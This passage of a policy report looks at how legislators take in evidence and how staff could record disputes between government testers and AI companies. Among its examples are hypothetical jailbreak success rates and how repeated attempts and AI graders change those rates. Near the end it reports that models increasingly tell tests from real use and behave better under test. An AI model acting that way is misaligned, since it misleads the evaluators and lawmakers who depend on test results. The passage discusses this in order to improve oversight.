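Even if Congress required CAISI to send it every evaluation, the results would affect a law only if members understood them and were willing to act on them. Researchers have studied both conditions by giving evidence to randomly chosen politicians and comparing them with politicians who did not get it. They chose at random because politicians who ask for evidence may be unusually willing to act on it. Most of the politicians in these experiments worked in state or local government.

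### Briefings in members' offices

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in the lower house of an unnamed American state, where Zelizer was an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of members from both parties. He briefed 76 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from the 16 about veterans then before the house. None refused to meet him. He gave them a short printed summary of the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost, and talked them through it. He also told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

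Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator had publicly supported by cosponsoring them. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had been briefed on, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 9.6. That is a large effect for one short meeting, though legislators still did not cosponsor about six in seven of the bills they were briefed on.

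Zelizer's briefing on one bill was critical because the bill contained a serious drafting error. The sponsor later corrected the error, and 93 per cent of the legislators who had not received the briefing voted for the bill. Support was 17 percentage points lower among those who had. Only about 19 members received the briefing, so the gap amounts to roughly three votes. Still, it suggests that legislators who hear about a fault may remain wary after it is fixed. A tester who reports a failed safeguard should therefore tell the same legislators if the company fixes it.

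The briefings also influenced lawmakers who did not attend them. Using this experiment and a repeat the next year, Zelizer found that sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80 per cent of the effect of a direct briefing, but only for bills that reached the floor, where members had to vote. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), he attributes the link between members' positions to how closely they work together.

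A government tester might not get the same results. Helping veterans is popular, and of the six bills that reached a vote, only the flawed one received any votes against. The briefings also mostly persuaded legislators already inclined to support a bill, which widened the gap between the two sides. By contrast, when a caucus of new members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills, support rose most among members outside the sponsor's party.

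In another field experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

### From a briefing to a policy

Cosponsoring a bill requires little of a legislator. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured whether Brazilian mayors changed what their governments did. These mayors can adopt many policies without a legislature's vote.

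From a sample of 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what trials of such letters had found and gave each mayor a printed summary. About 38 per cent of those invited came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of the municipalities in the comparison group were using the letters. Attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Being invited raised it by only about four, because most invited mayors did not attend.

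The mayors had good reasons to say yes, since the letters were cheap and brought in revenue, and no company stood to lose from them. The researchers acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The experiment shows that a short session can have effects more than a year later, but it does not show that evidence would overcome a well-funded opponent.

### The same facts from a staffer and from an advocate

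A year after the first briefings, Zelizer and two colleagues returned to the same legislature to test whether the messenger mattered. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that a legislative staffer briefed some members, and a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes, briefed others. Both gave the same information in person.

| Source of the briefing | Share of bills cosponsored | Effect after allowing for which bills each group received |
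|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | – |
| Advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points (standard error 2.1) |
| Staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points (standard error 3.1) |

The middle column overstates the staffer's success because two popular bills happened to be assigned disproportionately to the staffer. The last column corrects for this. Given its standard errors, the staffer's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +10 points. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that legislators trusted the staffer more.

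In three further trials, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in another state. The emails did not make legislators more likely to post support for the colleges' programmes on Twitter. Few legislators in any group posted anything, so these trials could have missed a small effect.

If legislators did discount the advocate, there are two likely reasons. They may have been wary because he wanted the bills to pass, in which case a tester with no position on a bill should do better than a company's lobbyist. Or they may simply have trusted someone who worked for the legislature. An AISI tester would then be an outsider too, and the same finding might persuade more members if it came from the House of Commons Library.

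The experiment does not show how legislators treat a source with money at stake, because the advocate was not selling anything. Two well-known experiments on financial interests studied people other than legislators. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for its trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. They discounted company-funded trials whether the trials were well or poorly designed.

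In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the students did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

The doctors discounted company-funded trials regardless of their quality, and the students didn't discount them enough. If legislators are similar, telling them that a company paid for a safety study will lead some to reject sound evidence and leave others too trusting. They would also need the study's methods, or another test of the same product, to judge how much the funding affected the result.

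### Numbers that contradict a politician's views

Politicians can misread a simple table when they dislike what it shows. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39 per cent of the country's total. The experiment concerned whether public bodies or private firms should provide public services, an issue that divides Danish parties. One group of councillors saw these invented figures and had to say which school performed better.

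| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The public school has more satisfied parents, but the private school has the higher satisfaction rate, 84 per cent against 77. Another group saw the same numbers for "School A" and "School B". For some councillors, the researchers swapped the rows so that the public school had the higher rate. They also ran a similar test about road maintenance.

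With neutral labels, between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, and their political views made no significant difference. With the real labels, an estimated 84 to 98 per cent of councillors whose views best fitted the right answer found it, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views fitted it least. The effect of political views was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

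In a further test, the researchers showed councillors one, three or five rows of results for patients recovering from injuries, with every row favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap between the two political extremes grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five, although the researchers had expected more evidence to help. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the answer became better at finding it, rising from 77 to 92 per cent correct, while those who disliked it changed little. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but that increase was not statistically significant.

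In this experiment, extra evidence mostly failed to help the politicians who most needed it, but it would be wrong to tell officials that more evidence drives politicians further from the truth. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, were more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying clear evidence for years. The experiment could not test this expectation because it surveyed politicians at a single sitting.

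Baekgaard and colleagues gave the same tests to 1,006 members of the Danish public. These people also misread the school figures when they disliked the answer, but their views had no clear effect on how they read the road figures, and extra rows did not increase the bias. The differences between politicians and the public were not statistically significant, so these councillors' experience with official figures did not noticeably protect them from bias.

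Legislators on either side of a dispute about AI could make the same mistake. One who wants to attract AI companies might misread a table in which a safeguard fails, and one who distrusts those companies might misread a table in which it works. In the Danish test, councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. Printing the percentages would remove one opportunity for error, although the researchers did not test whether it removed the bias. A committee's staff could also use neutral labels, showing members the results for "Model A" and "Model B" and letting them decide which was safer before revealing the names.

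### How people weigh uncertainty and good news

A test result usually comes with some uncertainty, which a legislator should take into account. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how 400 government officials, development-bank and aid staff, and researchers handle such uncertainty. None took part as legislators. Participants predicted how much a programme, such as school meals, would raise school enrolment. They then saw results from invented studies that were better or worse than they had predicted, and predicted again.

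In most of the analyses, participants changed their estimates more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. They also paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vivalt and Coville simulated a person with both habits reading six studies. That person would expect a programme to work about 9 per cent better than an unbiased reader would, and their range of likely effects would be 31 per cent too narrow.

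Hjort and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors and a quarter local legislators. On average, participants were willing to give up prize-draw tickets worth about $36 to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. About three quarters changed their predictions after reading the result. The experiment found little sign that good news changed predictions more than bad news did, but was not precise enough to rule that out.

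If legislators do favour good news, companies announcing products usually have an advantage over regulators objecting to them. The advantage would be greater when legislators see only the company's version, as they did when press releases left out most of the FDA's reasons for refusing a drug. Technical staff may be biased too, since Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the biases of policymakers and those of researchers.

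Both experiments suggest that sample sizes are a good way to convey uncertainty. The Brazilian officials paid more for large studies than for small ones and gave the large ones more weight, though probably less than they should have. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to sample sizes than to equivalent confidence intervals. A legislator may therefore make better use of "31 of 200 attempts" than of a percentage with a confidence interval.

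Uncertainty can also lead people to favour more research. Vivalt and Coville had 308 of their participants divide money between two programmes and further research, knowing that one participant's choices would be carried out. Participants who saw wider confidence intervals for one programme gave it 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. An official who admits that a result is uncertain may lose some support for immediate action but gain some support for more testing.

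### Whom Congress hears

Outside experiments, legislators largely choose whom they hear from. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, classifies 755,540 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Of these, 25 per cent came from government agencies, 17 per cent from companies, trade associations and agricultural groups combined, and about 8 per cent from universities and think tanks.

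Agency and research witnesses used the highest share of words associated with analysis, such as words that convey reasoning. That share does not indicate whether the witnesses were right.

Despite agencies' large share, officials may not get an equal chance to answer an industry claim. Committees invited officials and researchers at higher rates when they were exploring a subject without a bill, and turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups when they were considering a particular bill. A CAISI engineer might therefore testify about model safety while a committee is exploring the subject, but be absent later when a trade body tells the committee what the resulting bill would cost.

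Committees also invited relatively fewer officials when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, especially to hearings on the president's priorities. They invited more academics and think-tank researchers instead. If the new Democratic chairs follow this pattern from January 2027, they will rely more on outside experts, who cannot see CAISI's unpublished results.

Congress's own resources also affect whom it hears. After the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, the committees that had relied most on information produced inside Congress called far fewer scientific and technical witnesses. With the closure, they lost the office's reports and, it seems, some of their ability to find outside experts.

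The parties also differ in how much research they use. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang reported in 2025 that congressional committees were nearly twice as likely to cite scientific papers in their documents under Democratic control as under Republican control, and that the two parties' committees rarely cited the same papers. Citation counts don't show which party understood the research better, since a committee can cite a paper selectively. But an official who relies on published research to settle a dispute may find that it persuades one party more than the other.

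### Briefing, table, witness or long report

None of these experiments gave legislators both a regulator's document and a company's document about the same product, and none directly compared a briefing, a table, a personal witness and a long report. Choosing among these formats therefore means reasoning from experiments done for other purposes.

Short in-person briefings have the best experimental support. They worked for Zelizer's legislators and for the mayors who attended the Brazilian session, and both groups also received printed material to keep. Briefings suit findings that members can grasp in a few minutes, such as how often a safeguard failed. If officials cannot brief members themselves, the legislature's own advisers could do so using published results.

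A table on its own is riskier. The Danish councillors had all the figures they needed, and many still chose the wrong answer. A table is safer when it addresses one question, shows the rates, and someone is there to correct misreadings. Adding rows is unlikely to persuade a member who dislikes the answer.

A witness who testifies in person can answer questions, which matters when a company disputes how officials ran a test. The hearings with Hansen and Graham drew attention to their findings, but nobody can know how the same senators would have reacted to a written summary. The experiments also don't show whether it helps to break down a national estimate by senators' states, as Graham did in his tables.

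A long report is a poor way to reach a busy member, but a short briefing needs one to support it. Committee staff need the report's full methods to check the briefing, and the company needs the same detail to reply properly. The Danish results give reason to doubt that the report's length will persuade anyone.

Legislatures could test these choices themselves with few resources. Zelizer's experiment needed only an intern, some printed summaries and the approval of the legislature's leaders. The House of Commons Library, for example, could send a one-page summary of a published AISI evaluation to a random half of the 650 MPs and the full document to the other half. A few days later, it could ask both groups what AISI had tested and found.

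## How to write down a disagreement with a company

Legislators can learn from a one-page summary that government testers and a company disagree, yet still not know what the disagreement is about. The two sides may dispute the data, the method that produced them, what they mean, or how much risk is acceptable. More evidence can, at least in principle, settle a dispute about data, method or meaning, but how much risk to accept is for lawmakers to decide.

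### Labelling the disagreement

Staff can label each point in a document with the kind of disagreement it involves. The examples below concern a model's safeguards, the features that make it refuse dangerous requests.

| Label | What staff might write | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "We recorded six failures. The company says its logs show four." | Compare the two sets of records |
| Method | "The company made each request once. We made each one up to ten times." | Repeat the test with a method that both sides accept |
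| Meaning | "We think ordinary criminals could copy these attacks. The company thinks only specialists could." | Collect more evidence, for example from less skilled testers |
| Acceptable risk | "We agree with the company that about 3 attacks in 100 succeed. The company considers that low enough for release." | Lawmakers decide |

A description of results can easily turn into an inference or a judgement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40 per cent of those on the usual one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who expects the same difference in other patients is making an inference. A doctor who calls the new treatment "superior" is also making a judgement, because side effects and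 cost matter too. Similarly, a company that says "our tests show that the model is safe" is describing its test results, inferring how the model will behave outside the tests, and judging that behaviour to be safe enough.

Even a plain score can involve an unstated inference. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report that distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar questions, and two people can agree on the first but disagree about the second.

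Companies and officials both have reasons to present a dispute about acceptable risk as a dispute about facts. A company that gains from delay can blame a gap in the data and ask for another study. Officials can present their own caution as a scientific finding. A committee can check by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they used the same estimate of the failure rate. If they would, the dispute is about acceptable risk.

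### Zero failures in 300 attempts

In a hypothetical case, a company tells a committee that nobody got past its new model's safeguards in 300 attempts. Testers at a government institute then make 200 attempts and succeed in 6. The two results seem to contradict each other.

The company's result does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the safeguards fail in a proportion *p* of attempts, and that one attempt does not affect the next. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the company's result, set that chance at 5 per cent:

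(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With 300 attempts, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. If people made a million such attempts on the released model, as many as 10,000 could succeed without contradicting the company's test. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 attempts without a failure.

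Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had performed a series of operations without a particular complication, and advised using it when there were more than 30 cases.

The government testers succeeded in 6 of 200 attempts, which gives a failure rate of 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. The lower end of that interval is roughly equal to the company's upper limit, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. If both tests had measured the same failure rate and produced six failures in total, all six would have occurred in the government's test only about once in 250 times.

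The tests probably measured different things. Suppose a single request gets past the safeguards 0.3 per cent of the time. If the company counts each request as one attempt, it has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts. If the government testers count up to ten requests for the same thing as one attempt, and record a success if any of them works, their expected success rate is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so both results can be correct for the same model.

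Published research contains larger differences of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, examined a paper that reported an 89 per cent success rate for one method of attack and 31 per cent for another. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each harmful request, and the second from a single reply. They also put 160 requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, with no tricks except a setting that made its replies more varied. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. Another team had reported 31 per cent for a single try, though the two teams did not grade replies in exactly the same way.

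Testers' skill can matter as much as their persistence. If the company's testers used standard requests and the government's were security specialists, the company measured the risk from casual misuse and the government measured the risk from experts. Which figure matters more to a legislator depends on whether they are more worried about teenagers or organised criminals.

The government testers could also be wrong. Testers often use a second AI model to grade replies, and graders make mistakes in both directions:

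measured failure rate = (share of real failures the grader catches × true rate) + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

If the true failure rate is zero but the grader wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless replies, the testers should still expect to report 6 failures in 200 replies. Someone therefore needs to read the flagged replies.

The requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another team had treated as breaches of OpenAI's policy on political activity. They judged that answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

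### The comparison on one page

A committee does not need most of this arithmetic. Staff could put the same hypothetical case on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| The company's words | "In 300 attempts, nobody got past our safeguards." (Safety report, 4 May) |
| Evidence for them | The company's employees made 300 requests, once each. An AI model graded the replies |
| What government staff tested | The version on sale, with its safeguards on. Four security specialists pursued 200 goals and made up to ten requests for each. Two people read every reply that counted as a failure |
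| Results | Company: 0 of 300 (0%, upper limit about 1%). Staff: 6 of 200 (3%, interval 1.1% to 6.4%) |
| Money and access | Each side paid for its own test. The company supplied the model to the government and could refuse to supply the next one |
| What staff are withholding, and why | The wording of the six successful attacks, because criminals could reuse it. The company has a copy |
| What would change the staff's view | No successes when the same testers try a repaired version, or evidence that the six replies would be useless in a real attack |
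| Kind of disagreement | Method. Both sides accept each other's counts |
| Question for lawmakers | Is a 3% success rate for persistent specialists acceptable in a product on public sale? |

Staff should quote the company exactly, because a loose paraphrase can turn a true statement into a false one. The government's result would contradict the paraphrase "nobody can get past our safeguards", but it does not contradict the company's actual statement that "nobody got past our safeguards in 300 attempts".

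Staff should report counts as well as percentages, and include both sides' uncertainty. Comparing the company's upper limit with the staff's best estimate would be unfair. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can mix methods and produce incoherent assessments. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that a deliberately cautious limit can mislead people who use it in later calculations. It recommends being "candid" instead of conservative and using all the available information. For instance, if the company had tested ten similar models without a failure, staff should mention that.

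Several of these fields match the advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED). The paper recommends that testers state a test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest, and give confidence intervals for almost every result. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

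CAISI gives similar advice on uncertainty in draft guidance that NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims appropriately.

ISED's list covers tests in general, so it does not include the company's claim. It also leaves out what would change the tester's mind, which can show whether the tester's position depends on evidence. If staff cannot name any result that would satisfy them, they may be objecting to the level of risk or to the product itself. The committee should also ask the company what would change its mind.

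ISED suggests handling secrecy by giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and to the developer, who needs to know about a fault to fix it. A legislative committee could count as an overseer, although ISED does not mention legislatures. Even the public version should describe in general terms how the testers worked.

Government testers have only partly agreed on methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out good practice developed by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends that testers define what they are measuring before they start and score every model's answers by the same criteria. Testers may adapt their prompts to each model when they want to find out the most it can do, because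 a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model look weak. But the guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results, so it would not settle the hypothetical dispute.

To avoid the confusion that the joint document on aducanumab caused, staff should write the page themselves and let the company attach a signed reply.

### "Not shown to raise risk"

Suppose a study finds that patients on a new painkiller are 1.5 times as likely to have a heart attack as patients on an older one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference in risk, so the company can fairly say that the study has not shown that the drug raises the risk.

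The study does not justify saying that the drug doesn't raise the risk of a heart attack, because its interval includes risk ratios from 0.9 to 2.5. Among a million patients who normally have a 1 per cent yearly risk, a ratio of 0.9 means 1,000 fewer heart attacks a year, 1.5 means 5,000 more and 2.5 means 15,000 more. An honest summary would give the best estimate, 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, and say that the study was too small to rule out either no increase or a much larger one.

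This distinction was behind Graham's complaint in his Vioxx testimony that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed "with 95% or greater certainty" that it was not. He called this barrier almost insurmountable because it often required studies too large to carry out.

Graham was right that a regulator should not treat "not shown to be harmful" as "safe". His result for low-dose Vioxx narrowly missed the 95 per cent standard, but Merck's APPROVe trial pointed to a real risk at that dose. His high-dose result met the standard, however, so the standard does not explain why his managers resisted a warning about the high dose.

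His two analogies are less sound. He told the senators that most people take an umbrella when there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, while the FDA would wait for 95 per cent. He also asked them to imagine a pistol with 90 bullets in its 100 chambers, which the FDA would consider unloaded. Both analogies treat the 95 per cent as the probability that a drug is harmful, but a significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. For the hypothetical painkiller, that is about 12 per cent of the time, which does not mean that the drug has an 88 per cent chance of being harmful. That probability also depends on other evidence, such as whether similar drugs cause heart attacks.

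Comparing the painkiller to a pistol also makes the danger to each patient seem greater than it is. Even if it were certain that the drug raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, it would cause one extra heart attack per 200 patients each year.

The main reply to Graham is that a weaker standard of proof produces more false alarms. Suppose researchers investigate 1,000 suspected side effects, 100 of them real. Their studies are large enough to detect 80 per cent of the real ones under the stricter standard below, and they test only for increases in risk.

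| Researchers raise an alarm if chance alone would produce such a result | Real side effects found | Real side effects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of the time | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| At most 20% of the time | 95 | 5 | 180 |

The weaker standard finds 15 more real side effects but raises 135 more false alarms. False alarms can also hurt people, because patients may give up a drug that works or switch to one with worse side effects. Kweder began the FDA's testimony at the same hearing by stressing the health benefits of modern drugs (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004).

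Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how serious the side effects are and what the regulator does about an alarm. People take an umbrella at an 80 per cent chance of rain partly because carrying one is easy, but they might want a more certain forecast before cancelling an outdoor wedding. Similarly, a regulator could add a warning or order a new trial on fairly weak evidence and ask for stronger evidence before banning a drug. Statisticians can calculate how many mistakes of each type a standard would cause. Deciding how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms is a choice about acceptable risk, and Congress could make that choice in law.

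### Formats that already exist

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, puts a summary-of-findings table near the front of its reviews. Each row covers one outcome and gives the risk with and without the treatment, the number of patients and studies, and a rating of how certain the evidence is. For the hypothetical painkiller, the heart attack row would show 10 per 1,000 patients a year on the older drug and 15 on the new one, with a range of 9 to 25.

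Cochrane's reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and lower the rating for faults such as biased studies, inconsistent results or too few patients. The rating also guides their wording. If they rated this evidence as low-certainty, they would write that the drug "may" increase heart attacks, which is more informative than "not shown to raise risk" and does not overstate the case.

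But the table gives only the reviewers' rating. A government version for a disputed product would need a second column with the company's rating and its reasons. A legislator could then see, for example, that both sides accepted the figure of 15 per 1,000 but that the company thought the study was biased.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a more elaborate vocabulary. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. When the panel can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Legislators can use these terms to see how the panel's judgement changes over time. In 2007 the panel judged it "very likely" that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 it raised this to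 "extremely likely", meaning at least 95 per cent.

Readers do not always understand the words as the panel intends. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported that people who read sentences from the panel's reports often took "very likely" to mean well under 90 per cent. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A tester who tells a committee that an attack is "likely" to work for ordinary criminals should therefore add the percentage and say whether the figure comes from a test or from judgement.

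Agreeing on one term can also hide a minority view. In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the panel's emphasis on consensus had led it to say too little about the chance of a large rise in sea level from melting ice sheets. In a dispute with a company, averaging the two sides' opinions would hide the disagreement, which is what the committee most needs to see. It would be better to print "staff: likely; company: unlikely" and explain the difference.

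The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) had to describe disagreements among more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the work, and AISI provided part of its secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves decisions about acceptable risk to governments.

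The report's most useful technique is to trace a disagreement back to the assumptions behind it. Some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, while others expect large falls in wages and jobs. The report attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A legislator can ask a witness about those assumptions.

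The report is less specific about who disagrees. Bengio and colleagues write that contributors largely agree on the core findings but differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views, so readers cannot tell whether 2 experts or 50 rejected a particular sentence. Readers would learn more from signed dissents like those at the US nuclear regulator, though a report with 100 contributors might become very long if everyone wrote one.

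According to the report, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so they may behave better during tests. This could affect any comparison between a company's tests and a government's. If the model did so in the hypothetical case, both the company's 0 per cent and the government's 3 per cent could be too low. Staff should record any sign that the model recognised the test.

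The report's reference list puts an asterisk beside any work that an AI company published or whose authors are mostly affiliated with one. This takes up almost no space and does not require anyone to dismiss the work. The asterisk does not reveal a company's influence on the report itself. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the draft's reviewers. The report names them but does not show which passages changed because of their comments.
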